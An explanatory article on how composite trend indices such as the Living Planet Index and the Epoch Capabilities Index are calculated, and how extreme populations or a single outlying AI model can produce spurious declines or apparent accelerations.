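# How composite indices of AI capability and risk trends can mislead

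## How a composite trend index is calculated

A composite index is a single number calculated from many measurements. A consumer price index combines the prices of many goods, and a stock market index combines the values of many shares. Statisticians recalculate the number for each new date and plot the results as a line, which people use as shorthand for the cost of living or the state of the market.

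Ecologists and AI researchers have both built composite trend indices. The Living Planet Index (LPI) summarizes how the sizes of monitored animal populations have changed since 1970. The Zoological Society of London, a conservation charity, manages it in partnership with WWF, another conservation organization. It is one of the indicators for the international biodiversity targets that governments agreed in 2022. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, places AI models released since 2023 on one scale of general capability. Researchers have used the method behind the ECI to look for sudden accelerations in AI progress.

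A composite trend index can fall because animals are disappearing, or rise because AI models are getting better. It can also move because of the data that went into it or how it was calculated. The result is a spurious trend: a rise, fall or change of pace that did not happen in the thing measured. Ecologists have argued for years about how much of the decline in the Living Planet Index (LPI) is spurious, and the same question arises for indices of AI capability and AI risk.

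### Why anyone combines measurements

A composite index combines multiple series, each a set of repeated measurements of one thing. A series might be the yearly counts of one herd, or the scores of successive AI models on one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models).

A single series is a poor guide to the overall trend. Our World in Data's explainer *Living Planet Index* (2022) reports that the number of black rhinos in Tanzania fell from 3,795 in 1980 to 160 in 2017, while the number in Botswana rose from 30 to 50.

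Benchmarks are just as narrow, and they also become less useful as models improve. Once models get nearly everything right, a benchmark is saturated and can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the original method behind the ECI. Very hard tests have the opposite problem. Early language models of quite different ability would all score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both probably ace the much easier WinoGrande. Each benchmark registers progress only over a limited range of ability, so measuring a trend over many years requires combining several of them.

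### From animal counts to the Living Planet Index

The LPI uses counts that biologists made in particular places for their own reasons, not as part of a planned survey of the planet. ZSL collects these counts from journals, databases and government reports. *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) sets out the current method. A series qualifies if it has measurements from at least two years and the observers used the same method on the same population throughout. A population here means the animals of one species monitored in one place. The measurement can be a headcount, a density, or a stand-in such as the number of nests.

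Nests and headcounts do not add up to anything sensible. The LPI gets around this by using relative change only. For each population and each year, the analysts take the logarithm of the ratio between that year's size and the size a year earlier:

dₜ = log₁₀(Nₜ / Nₜ₋₁)

N is the size of the population and t is the year. A population that halves has d = −0.301, one that doubles has d = +0.301, and one that stays the same has d = 0. Each population is compared only with its own past, so the units cancel.

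Most populations have gaps in their records, so many of the yearly sizes are estimates. If a population has six or more data points, the analysts fit a smooth curve (a generalized additive model) and take the yearly sizes from it. If it has fewer, or the curve fits badly, they assume a constant rate of change between counts. A population with 100 animals in 1980, 50 in 1990 and no counts in between therefore enters the index as ten yearly falls of 6.7%.

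For each year, the analysts then average d across the monitored populations of each species, and across the species in each broad group, such as birds or fish. They combine the groups within each region, and the regions within each of three systems (land, fresh water and sea), using weights that reflect how many known species each group or region contains. The three systems count equally in the global figure.

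Averaging the logarithms of n numbers and then exponentiating the result gives their geometric mean, which is the nth root of their product. Ecologists like the geometric mean for relative change because it treats halving and doubling as opposites. If one population halves and another doubles, the arithmetic mean of the changes (−50% and +100%) is a gain of 25%, but the geometric mean of the ratios (0.5 and 2) is exactly 1, or no change.

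The last step turns yearly changes into a line. The index starts at 1 in 1970, and the analysts multiply it by each year's average change in turn:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁ × 10^(d̄ₜ), with I = 1 in 1970

where d̄ₜ is the final average for year t.

In a made-up example, species A has two populations, of 200 and 50 animals, and species B has one population of 1,000. In the first year, the population of 200 falls to 100 and the others don't change. The d values for species A's two populations are −0.301 and 0, which average −0.151. Species B has a d value of 0, so the average across the two species is −0.075. The index therefore drops from 1 to 0.84, which is 10 to the power of −0.075.

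In the second year, the population of 50 falls to 40, while species B grows from 1,000 to 1,200. The average log change is now −0.048 for species A and +0.079 for species B. The mean of the two is +0.015, which corresponds to a factor of 1.036, so the index rises to 0.84 × 1.036 = 0.87.

After two years the index is therefore down by 13%, although the number of animals has risen by 7%, from 1,250 to 1,340. Both figures are correct. The index weights the two species equally, however many animals each has, and the typical species in this example did become rarer.

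In this example all three series cover the whole period, so comparing the last year directly with the first would give the same 0.87. In the real database, series begin and end in different years, and the year-by-year chain lets a population first counted in 1995 contribute from 1995 onward. It also means that the populations behind one link of the chain can differ from those behind the next, which creates problems of its own.

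Several further steps lie outside the formulas. Deinet, Marconi and colleagues (2024), in *LPR 2024 Technical Supplement*, describe them for the 2024 edition:

- The analysts cap any yearly change at a tenfold rise or fall, which keeps d between −1 and +1.
- Where two surveys cover the same animals over the same period, they keep only one, usually the larger or more complete.
- They take out individual populations whose presence visibly shifts a global or regional trend, even when the counts themselves are sound.
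- They smooth the finished line with a three-year running average, holding the first and last values fixed.

Most of these steps stop odd data from producing odd results, but each is a decision that someone else could have made differently.

### What the 73% means

The latest edition appeared in October 2026. ZSL's *Living Planet Index* page gives an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022, across 35,803 populations of 5,790 vertebrate species. The index therefore fell from 1 to 0.27, or about 2.5% a year if spread evenly over the 52 years. It ends in 2022 because counts take time to reach the journals from which ZSL gathers much of its data.

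The 2024 edition also reported 73%, for 1970 to 2020, and the 2022 edition reported 69%, for 1970 to 2018. The three headline figures are separate estimates of a long decline, so the differences between them don't measure recent changes in wildlife. Ritchie (2026) explains why in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*. Each edition adds populations and species to the database, which shifts the whole trend line, including the parts that cover the 1980s and 1990s. ZSL also stopped including non-native species between the 2022 and 2024 editions.

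A more common mistake is to read the figure as the share of animals lost. News headlines have claimed that the Earth has lost 68% of its wildlife, or that humanity has wiped out 60% of animal populations. The index measures neither, as its producers have repeatedly said.

Marconi, McRae and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Dive into the Living Planet Index*, illustrate the point with a population of birds that falls from 25 to 5, a population of bears that falls from 50 to 45, and a population of sharks that falls from 20 to 8. The declines are 80%, 10% and 60%, so the average decline is 50%. Yet the total has gone from 95 animals to 58, a loss of 39%. (They use the arithmetic mean to keep the example simple. The geometric mean, which the LPI itself uses, gives a decline of 58%.)

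Here the index exaggerates the share of animals lost, though it can also understate it. The two rhino populations together lost 95% of their animals, but their geometric mean decline is 74%, because Botswana's small, growing population counts as much as Tanzania's large, collapsing one. So there is no rule of thumb for converting an LPI figure into a number of animals.

The figure also doesn't show the share of populations in decline. Ritchie reports that 50% of the populations in the 2026 data were declining, 43% were increasing and 7% were stable. The average falls so far because the declines tend to be larger than the increases and many of the declines are in heavily weighted groups.

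### From benchmark scores to the Epoch Capabilities Index

The LPI can compare each population with its own past. AI models cannot be ranked this way, because developers test their models on different benchmarks, and a score of 60% on an easy benchmark may show less capability than 10% on a hard one. Epoch AI therefore needs a way to estimate how hard each benchmark is.

It borrows one from educational testing. Item response theory is a family of statistical models for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives the version behind the ECI:

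expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the AI model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which the formula predicts a score of 50%. α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply its score rises with capability; Epoch AI calls it the slope. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this kind of curve a link function, and a different curve would space the same models differently along the scale.

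Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 is tested on WeirdML, a benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and a discrimination of 0.08. The gap between capability and difficulty is 4.6 points. Multiplying this gap by the discrimination of 0.08 gives 0.368, and σ(0.368) = 1 / (1 + 0.692) = 0.59, so the expected score is 59%.

ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has the same difficulty but a discrimination of 0.21. The same model now has 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966, and an expected score of 72%. The two benchmarks compare as follows in Epoch AI's figures:

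| | WeirdML (discrimination 0.08) | ARC-AGI (discrimination 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI has high discrimination, so it separates models very well when their capability is near its difficulty, but it barely separates models far above that level. A model with an ECI of 174 should score above 99% on it, compared with about 91% on WeirdML.

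Nobody knows C, D and α in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them from the scores alone. It estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations at once, by searching for the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores.

Overlapping tests make this work, even though it sounds circular. In a simplified example, two benchmarks both have a known discrimination of 0.1. Model A scores 60% on the first and 10% on the second. Model B has taken only the second, and scores 50%. Running the formula backwards puts model A 4 points above the difficulty of the first benchmark and 22 points below that of the second, and puts model B level with the second. Model B is therefore 22 points more capable than model A. Because model A's two results link the benchmarks' difficulties, we can also calculate that model B should score about 93% on the first benchmark, which it has never taken.

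With hundreds of models, there are many ties, and they do not agree perfectly because some models are unusually good at code and others at images. The fit is a compromise among these ties, and it assumes that one number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues concede that this is "of course not the case" but assume it for simplicity. In an example they give, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse, while on the image-based GeoBench several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

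### Fixing the scale

The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, much as with temperature. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every discrimination also leaves the predictions unchanged.

Epoch AI sets the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) using two AI models, much as the Celsius scale was set using the freezing and boiling points of water. It stretches and shifts the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models, and an ECI value has meaning only in comparison with other models' values. Epoch AI acknowledges this and says it may revisit the two anchors in future.

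The method has changed since its first publication. In 2025 Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks by least squares, choosing the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They had 1,324 of the 6,802 scores that a complete grid would contain, so about four-fifths were missing. They also used a different scale, on which zero was the difficulty of WinoGrande and GPT-5 came out at 2.65.

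Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian fit, which produces a probability distribution for each unknown instead of a single best value. The published ECI is the distribution's mean, with an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time if the statistical model is right. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the switch. The 2025 error bars came from a rougher procedure, in which the researchers adjusted one AI model's capability until the overall fit got 5% worse. The new fit also allows for more noise in some benchmarks than in others, and assumes less noise near the ends of the score range. For example, if a benchmark's scores typically differ from the expected score by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, they should differ by 6 points when it is 90%.

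The two anchors have no uncertainty under this scheme because they define the scale, not because anyone knows the capability of GPT-5 exactly. The interval around any other model describes its position relative to the anchors.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page explains that raw scores are rescaled before the fit so that random guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options per question, where guessing earns 25%, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%. If a benchmark has known errors, the highest attainable score counts as 100%. The first version of FrontierMath had faults in 43% of its problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so the highest attainable score was 57%, and a raw score of 28.5% counts as 50%. When a model has several results on one benchmark from different settings, the highest is used in the fit. A model then needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

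The current fit covers 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI reports scores for 264 models. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives ECI scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models have overtaken all three. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts those two models at the top of the index, and Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gives Fable 5.2 a score of 174.

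In the same newsletter, GPT-6 Astra scores 169, three points above Lee's figure. New benchmark results for Astra could explain the difference, but Epoch AI fits all the models' scores jointly, so results for other models can also move a model's score slightly.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in units of human time. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI model and records which ones it completes. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which its estimated chance of success is 50%. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in 2025.

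To find that length, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

A hypothetical model might have a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6, using logarithms to base 2 so that each doubling of task length counts as one step. A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the model's chance of completing it is σ(−1.2), or 23%. A fifteen-minute task is two doublings below the horizon, which gives a chance of 77%. Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon, and the model reaches 80% only on tasks of about twelve minutes or less. The horizon describes the length of the tasks, not how long the model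 takes to do them, so a model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in a few minutes.

METR's formula is nearly the same as the ECI formula, with capability on one side and difficulty on the other. Epoch AI infers difficulty from the pattern of AI scores, while METR measures it by timing people on the tasks. METR's result is therefore expressed in units of time, which people outside the field can understand, but it depends on the particular tasks and people used.

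The two measures have tended to agree. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted the relationship between estimated capability and the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). On their 2025 scale, the horizon doubled with every 0.19 units of capability. According to Epoch AI, it doubled with roughly every 5 points on the ECI at its launch. Newer comparisons of this kind call for some caution because METR's time horizons are now among the 59 benchmarks that go into the ECI.

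### The plain weighted average

There is a much simpler way to combine benchmarks. Pick a set of them, give each a weight so that the weights add up to 1, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is of this type. Anyone can check such an index with a calculator and change the weights if they dislike them.

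In a simple average of two equally weighted benchmarks, a model that scores 90% and 30% gets the same 60 as a model that scores 60% on both. A gain of ten percentage points counts the same on an easy benchmark as on a nearly impossible one, whereas the two gains would count very differently in the ECI formula. The average also cannot exceed 100, so it saturates when its benchmarks do. If a model has no result on the hardest benchmark, averaging its remaining scores will overstate its performance. The company that publishes the index therefore has to run every benchmark on every model or adopt a rule for missing scores.

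### The choices behind every index

The first step in building an index is choosing what to include. Since 2024 the LPI has covered only native vertebrates, which excludes plants and insects. The ECI includes only benchmarks that can be scored on a scale from 0 to 1, so it omits WebDev Arena, which rates models by head-to-head contests. Many of these decisions depend on what data is available. More people observe birds than frogs, and AI developers can choose which of their own results to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may select flattering scores, and counters this by running some benchmarks itself and using leaderboards that report every result.

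An index then converts its measurements to a common unit, which varies between indices. The unit may be change relative to a population's own past, distance from an estimated difficulty, human working time, or percentage points. Each unit makes some comparisons easy and others impossible. The LPI, for example, cannot show that one population is larger than another, because the first step of its calculation discards that information.

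A composite index also needs a rule for how much each series counts. In the LPI and in a plain weighted average, the weights are explicit. The ECI weights benchmarks implicitly when it is fitted to the data, so their influence can change whenever the data do. A benchmark with high discrimination and little noise has more influence on the estimates of models near its difficulty, while a benchmark on which a model scores close to 0% or 100% provides little information about that model's exact position.

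Index developers must also decide how to handle missing data. ZSL's analysts estimate values for missing years by fitting a curve or assuming a constant rate of change. Epoch AI leaves missing scores blank and relies on overlap in the benchmarks models have been tested on, but drops any model with too few informative results. Both approaches are reasonable, but both rely on assumptions in place of the missing measurements.

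The LPI is set to 1 in 1970, so all later values are measured against that year. Marconi and colleagues point out that people had already transformed much of Europe's wildlife by then. The ECI's two anchor models affect only the labels on its scale, but anyone drawing a trend through the scores must still choose its first and last dates.

Finally, the builders must decide whether to revise past values when new data arrive. ZSL recalculates its whole line for each edition, back to 1970, and Epoch AI refits all its models together. This keeps the latest version internally consistent and uses everything known so far. But a reader who compares a value from an old edition with one from a new edition may be measuring little more than the revision.

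## How a few extreme series can set the trend

An average can fall because most of its series fell a little or because a few fell a lot. The LPI is sensitive to a few steep falls because it averages logarithms, and the logarithm of a ratio has no lower limit. A population that halves has a natural log change of −0.69, while one that loses 98% of its animals in a year has a change of about −3.9.

An index of 2,000 equally weighted populations can halve in 50 years even if 99.65% of them stay level in any given year. This happens if seven populations, or 0.35%, have a log change of −3.94 each year. The average log change is then 0.0035 × (−3.94) = −0.0138 a year, which takes the index from 1 to e^(−0.69), or 0.50, after 50 years. The index would follow the same line if every population shrank by 1.4% a year.

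The seven can't be the same populations every year, because no population survives many years of 98% losses. Over the 50 years there would be 350 separate collapses. That is serious, but it is a different problem from a slow decline everywhere and calls for different conservation work.

With the LPI's tenfold cap on yearly changes, the index in this example would fall by a third instead of a half.

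### Removing the most extreme populations

*Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines* (Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the decline in the LPI came from widespread losses across many populations (the "catastrophic declines" hypothesis) or from extreme losses in a few populations while the rest stayed steady (the "clustered declines" hypothesis). The data covered about 14,700 populations of 3,510 species between 1970 and 2014.

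In these data the index fell by more than 50%. The researchers removed the populations with the steepest declines one by one, recalculating the index each time. After they removed 354 populations, or 2.4%, the index showed slight growth. When they instead removed the 2.4% that had grown most, the index fell by 71%.

The index is sensitive to its extreme values, but a test that removes only the lowest ones exaggerates that sensitivity, because doing so raises any average.

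Murali, de Oliveira Caetano and colleagues (2022), in *Emphasizing declining populations in the Living Planet Report*, therefore removed populations from both extremes, the steepest declines and the steepest increases. Their newer version of the database had 21,639 populations and an overall decline of 67%. Removing only the 3.1% with the steepest declines brought the overall decline to zero, as before. Removing the same number of populations, half from each extreme, left a decline of 65%. They had to remove 43% of the data in this balanced way before the decline disappeared.

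This looks like strong evidence that the decline is widespread. In their reply to Murali and colleagues, Leung and colleagues showed that it isn't. They simulated 10,000 populations, of which 5% declined extremely and 2.5% increased extremely. The rest had trends centred on zero, so by construction the typical population was stable. Then they trimmed the simulated and the real data in the same way:

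| Share of populations removed, half from each end | Decline in the real data | Decline in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 56% |
| 3% | 55% | 54% |
| 10% | 31% | 29% |
| 20% | 13% | 20% |

Two-sided trimming removes one growing population for every declining one. If there are twice as many extreme declines as extreme increases, the extreme increases run out first. Each further step then removes an extreme decline and an ordinary population that happened to be growing, so the average stays negative through many steps of trimming even though most of the populations are healthy.

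The table is evidence against a uniform decline. If every population had the same underlying decline, with ordinary variation on both sides, trimming equal numbers from each end would leave the average roughly unchanged. In the real data, removing a fifth of the populations shrinks the decline from 54% to 13%, so the steep falls in the tail account for much of the 54%.

Murali and colleagues were still right that extreme declines outnumbered extreme increases. By their count, Leung's method had set aside 147 extremely declining populations and only 58 extremely increasing ones. Reporting only the typical population leaves out this imbalance in the database.

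### Separating the extremes with a statistical model

Removal tests are partly arbitrary because the analyst decides how many populations to remove. In their main analysis, Leung and colleagues estimated that number from the data instead.

They divided the populations into the LPI's 57 systems. A system is a combination of habitat, region and animal group, such as the freshwater birds of the Indo-Pacific. Within a system, each population has its own underlying rate of change, and its yearly changes scatter around that rate:

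log(Nₜ / Nₜ₋₁) = μᵢ + yearly fluctuation

Here μᵢ is the underlying rate of population i. In the simplest version of the model, the rates in a system follow a single bell curve with mean θ. The other versions add a separate curve for extreme declines, a separate curve for extreme increases, or both. The researchers fitted all four versions to each system and kept the one that scored best on a standard criterion that rewards close fit and penalizes complexity. Populations with few counts have less influence on the estimates.

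This kind of model is called a mixture model, because it treats the data as a mixture of several groups without knowing in advance which population belongs to which. The results were as follows:

| Group | Share of populations | Mean log change a year | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme declines | about 1% | −3.94 | a 98% loss each year |
| Primary clusters (everything else) | 98.6% | −0.00035 | a 1.7% loss over 50 years |
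| Extreme increases | 0.4% | +3.51 | 33-fold growth each year |

Sixteen of the 57 systems had a cluster of extreme declines, and eight had a cluster of extreme increases. Extreme declines were most common among Arctic marine mammals, where they affected 7.6% of populations.

It seems implausible that an animal population would multiply by 33 every year, or keep losing 98%. Most of these extreme rates come from series with only a few counts, where a counting error or a single zero can look like a collapse. The word "cluster" also overstates the statistical evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, a lopsided distribution could lead the procedure to pick a mixture even if no distinct group exists. The model is therefore good evidence that a small tail has a large effect on the average, but weaker evidence that the tail is a separate natural phenomenon.

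The most quoted result is that 98.6% of populations showed no mean trend. Many were rising and many were falling, and the increases and declines roughly cancelled out across the globe, so the result does not mean that 98.6% of populations were stable.

They did not cancel out everywhere. In three systems, the primary cluster was declining strongly and with high certainty. These were freshwater mammals, freshwater birds and land birds, all in the Indo-Pacific. A strong decline means a log change below −0.015 a year, which adds up to a loss of about half over 50 years. Another seven systems had declines this steep but with less certainty, and four of those were groups of amphibians and reptiles. Together the ten systems held about 20% of all the populations but 61% of the strong declines, and 87% of the populations in them were declining strongly.

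Seven other systems were increasing with high certainty, six of them in temperate regions. A single global average offsets the Indo-Pacific losses with these gains, even though an increase in geese in Europe doesn't help river mammals in Asia.

The regional findings also need some caution. One of the three clearest cases, the freshwater mammals of the Indo-Pacific, is based on just 22 populations, and only two of those have ten or more counts.

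### Whether the method could miss a real decline

Loreau, Cardinale and colleagues (2022), in *Do not downplay biodiversity loss*, argued that Leung's model missed declines because the whole approach was not sensitive enough. Their main example was global warming. The Earth's average surface temperature has clearly risen since 1880, but they found that the mean yearly change from 1880 to 2019 was not significantly different from zero. The mean was +0.0082 °C a year, with a p-value of 0.38, so chance alone would often produce a figure that large. Leung's model also uses yearly changes, so it might overlook a slow decline in the same way.

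The average itself isn't at fault. When someone adds up yearly changes, all the intermediate years cancel:

mean yearly change = (last value − first value) / number of changes

Multiplying the average yearly rise of 0.0082 °C by 139 changes gives 1.1 °C, the warming that everyone agrees on. The uncertainty attached to that figure is the problem, because the test treats each year-to-year swing in temperature as if its effect were permanent. These swings are roughly a tenth of a degree, more than ten times the average yearly rise.

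In their reply to Loreau and colleagues, Leung and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations over 50 years. Each year's size was the previous year's size plus random growth or loss, so the populations had no underlying trend. Fitting a straight line to size against year, the method that easily detects warming, still found a "significant" trend in about 80% of them. Testing the yearly changes instead gave a false alarm in 5%, the rate the test is designed to have.

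Each side picked an example that suits its method. A hot year does not permanently raise the Earth's temperature, so later years return towards the underlying line and a straight-line fit works well. In Leung's simulation, a bad year leaves fewer animals to breed, and the population carries on from its new, lower level. It therefore wanders far from its starting point without any underlying trend. Real animal counts contain both kinds of variation, because a miscount affects only that year's figure and a lost breeding season also lowers later ones.

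Leung and colleagues also objected that a single temperature record is a poor comparison for thousands of populations. With 14,700 populations, an average of 15 years of data each and typical yearly fluctuations of 0.53 in log terms, they calculated that their method could detect a decline as small as 0.2% a year. The calculation can be reproduced in one line:

2 × 0.53 / √(14,700 × 15) ≈ 0.0023

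So the method would detect any important decline in the global total if all populations changed at the same rate. It is less sensitive for individual systems. The average system has about 258 populations, compared with 14,700 globally, so the formula gives a smallest detectable decline of about 1.7% a year. Differences between populations make that figure larger.

Loreau and colleagues' other example falls into this gap. They cited estimates that Europe lost 20% of its birds in the 30 years from 1980, and that North America lost 29% in the 48 years from 1970. Both are declines of 0.7% to 0.8% a year. By the same formula, detecting a decline of 0.75% a year takes some 1,300 populations. That rate is also only half as steep as the decline Leung and colleagues called strong, so a system could lose nearly a third of its birds in half a century and still appear among those with little or no trend.

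The bird figures don't directly contradict Leung's results, however, because they are totals of individual birds rather than average changes across populations. The European study behind the 20% figure reported that common species were declining rapidly while less abundant ones were increasing. The total can then fall even if the average change across populations is about zero.

A small share of populations drives most of the LPI's fall, and Loreau and colleagues offered no evidence against that. Their objection applies to the stronger interpretation that the other 98.6% are fine. For many individual systems, the data are too noisy to distinguish a stable group of animals from one that is slowly disappearing.

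### The cost of resisting outliers

One possible solution is to use the median, the middle value when the series are lined up in order. If fewer than half the series take extreme values, however large or small, the median still falls within the range of the rest.

The median's resistance to extreme values can also hide real changes. Suppose poisoning kills 98% of the animals in each of three populations out of a hundred, and the other 97 stay level. The geometric mean falls by 11% that year, and the median doesn't move. The counts are correct, and a conservation index should reflect the collapse. But if the same three readings came from surveyors who visited in the wrong month, the median would give the better answer. The two cases produce identical numbers, so no formula can distinguish them, and someone has to check the original surveys.

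Resistant averages are also less precise than the mean when the data follow a bell curve. The median then needs about 57% more data to reach the same precision. A trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the values at each end, falls between the two. If a real decline is so slow that it is barely detectable, the loss of precision may be enough to hide it.

Leung's mixture model is meant to avoid the choice by reporting the tail and the bulk separately. This seems better because readers can see both the collapses and the typical population, though the model still can't determine whether the collapses happened.

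### One model and an apparent acceleration

A single benchmark can't distort an AI index as much as a single population can distort the LPI. Benchmark scores stay between 0 and 1, and the ECI formula flattens out near both ends, so no result can move the index as much as a vanishing population moves the LPI.

The weak point is the later step of fitting a trend line to the models' scores. A frontier trend uses only models that set a new record when released, so it may cover a year or two of progress with only a dozen points. The newest point has the most leverage because it is at the end of the line, and there are no later points to check it against.

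This happened with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic made available only to selected partners. In the model's system card, a document describing its tests, Anthropic (April 2026) introduced the AECI, its own version of the ECI. The company wanted to know whether AI was starting to speed up AI research. Its safety policy sets a threshold at dramatic acceleration caused by automating that research, such as a doubling of the pace of progress. If capabilities were not accelerating at all, Anthropic could rule out such an effect.

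To run the test, the analysts took each of the company's models' highest AECI score from any setting and dropped models that did not advance the company's own frontier. They chose a breakpoint, the date at which the trend's rate could change, and fit one straight line before it and another after it. They then divided the later rate by the earlier one to get the acceleration. They did this three times, with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

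The estimated increase in the rate ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times, which includes a doubling, depending on the breakpoint. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier rates are nearly the same, so almost all of the difference comes from the later segment. That segment covers three models if it begins at Opus 4.5 and two if it begins at Opus 4.6.

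Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April. Because they are two months apart, each point of error in the gap between their scores changes the estimated rate by six points a year. An error of three points, which is well within the usual uncertainty for a frontier model, changes it by 18 points a year, more than the earlier rate itself.

Anthropic reported error bars and described those for Mythos Preview as quite large. It produced them by refitting the scale 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty, because few were hard enough to measure the new model well. The error bars show how much a score depends on that choice, but not how much the trend depends on which models are included.

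A leave-one-out test checks whether a conclusion depends on a single observation. The analyst recalculates the result with each observation left out in turn and sees whether the conclusion changes. Here the outcome is obvious without any calculation, because there is no acceleration without Mythos Preview.

This doesn't prove that the acceleration was spurious. When a real acceleration begins, the first model to show it is the only evidence. Waiting for several more models reduces the influence of outliers, but it also means detecting a real change months late. The company attributed the acceleration to specific advances by human researchers, made without significant help from AI. It based this on interviews with the people involved and said it could not publish the details.

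The system card also describes a check for whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The analysts refitted the scale as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then. Even so, the card concludes that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method.

### What later models added

A one-off jump and a lasting acceleration look the same at first and diverge only later. Suppose capability normally rises by 15 points a year, and one model adds a further six points that won't be repeated. Two months after the breakpoint, the total gain is 2.5 + 6 = 8.5 points, or 51 points a year, which is 3.4 times the normal rate. If progress then returns to normal for a year, the gain over 14 months is 23.5 points, or about 20 points a year. The apparent acceleration has shrunk to 1.3 times the normal rate, although no one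 has corrected an error.

The first evidence after Mythos Preview suggested a one-off jump. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, but Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only 1.0 point above it. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator thezvi took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was so far above the trend because it was a larger model. If so, the jump came from moving up to a larger class of model, which Anthropic can't do every two months.

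In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had also been on the old trend, but that Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were above it, at 161.3 and 162.1. Opus 5 was the first Opus-class model to beat the trend, which is hard to explain by size alone. Anthropic did not see a further change in rate, but called the picture "not conclusive".

None of the three Opus models affected the official acceleration ratio. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored below Mythos Preview, so they were not on the frontier. Opus 5 had nominally the highest score so far, but Anthropic treated it as non-frontier too because its score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's.

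Counting only record scores makes sense for tracking the best available capability, but it is a lopsided way to test for acceleration. An unusually high score enters the trend immediately. The ordinary scores that follow would suggest that the high one was a fluke or a one-time jump, but they are left out unless they set a new record. Ecologists debated whether to trim both ends of their data, whereas a frontier trend automatically excludes the low end.

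### Leaving out one model at a time

The public ECI draws on more data because it includes models from every major developer. A table from Epoch AI, using data from September 1, 2026, lists 13 models that have set a record since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first is OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 136.6 in September 2024, and the last is Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026. Between those two models, the record rose by an average of 14.9 points a year.

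An end-to-end rate depends entirely on its two endpoints, so these are the models to remove:

| Models included | Rate from end to end |
|---|---|
| All 13 record-setters | 14.9 points a year |
| Without o1-mini | 13.4 points a year |
| Without Claude Fable 5 | 15.6 points a year |

Epoch AI's method, which fits a straight line through all the record-setters, is steadier still. With all 13 models, the line rises 14.2 points a year. Leaving out any one of them gives a rate between 13.8 and 14.6, so no single model is responsible for this trend.

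Competition between developers helps here, because when one record-setting model drops out, another of similar ability can often replace it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on the same day as o1-mini, and o1-preview scored less than a point lower.

But the comparison with the AECI is not quite fair, because the public figure is an average rate over 21 months, while the disputed AECI figure is a change of rate over the last two to five months. Over short periods, the public index is just as volatile. It rose at 24 points a year in the seven weeks between two record-setting models, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, and at 6 points a year in the next seven weeks, up to Claude Fable 5. Someone who judged the pace of AI progress by the latest record would have seen a sharp acceleration in April 2026 and a sharp slowdown in June.

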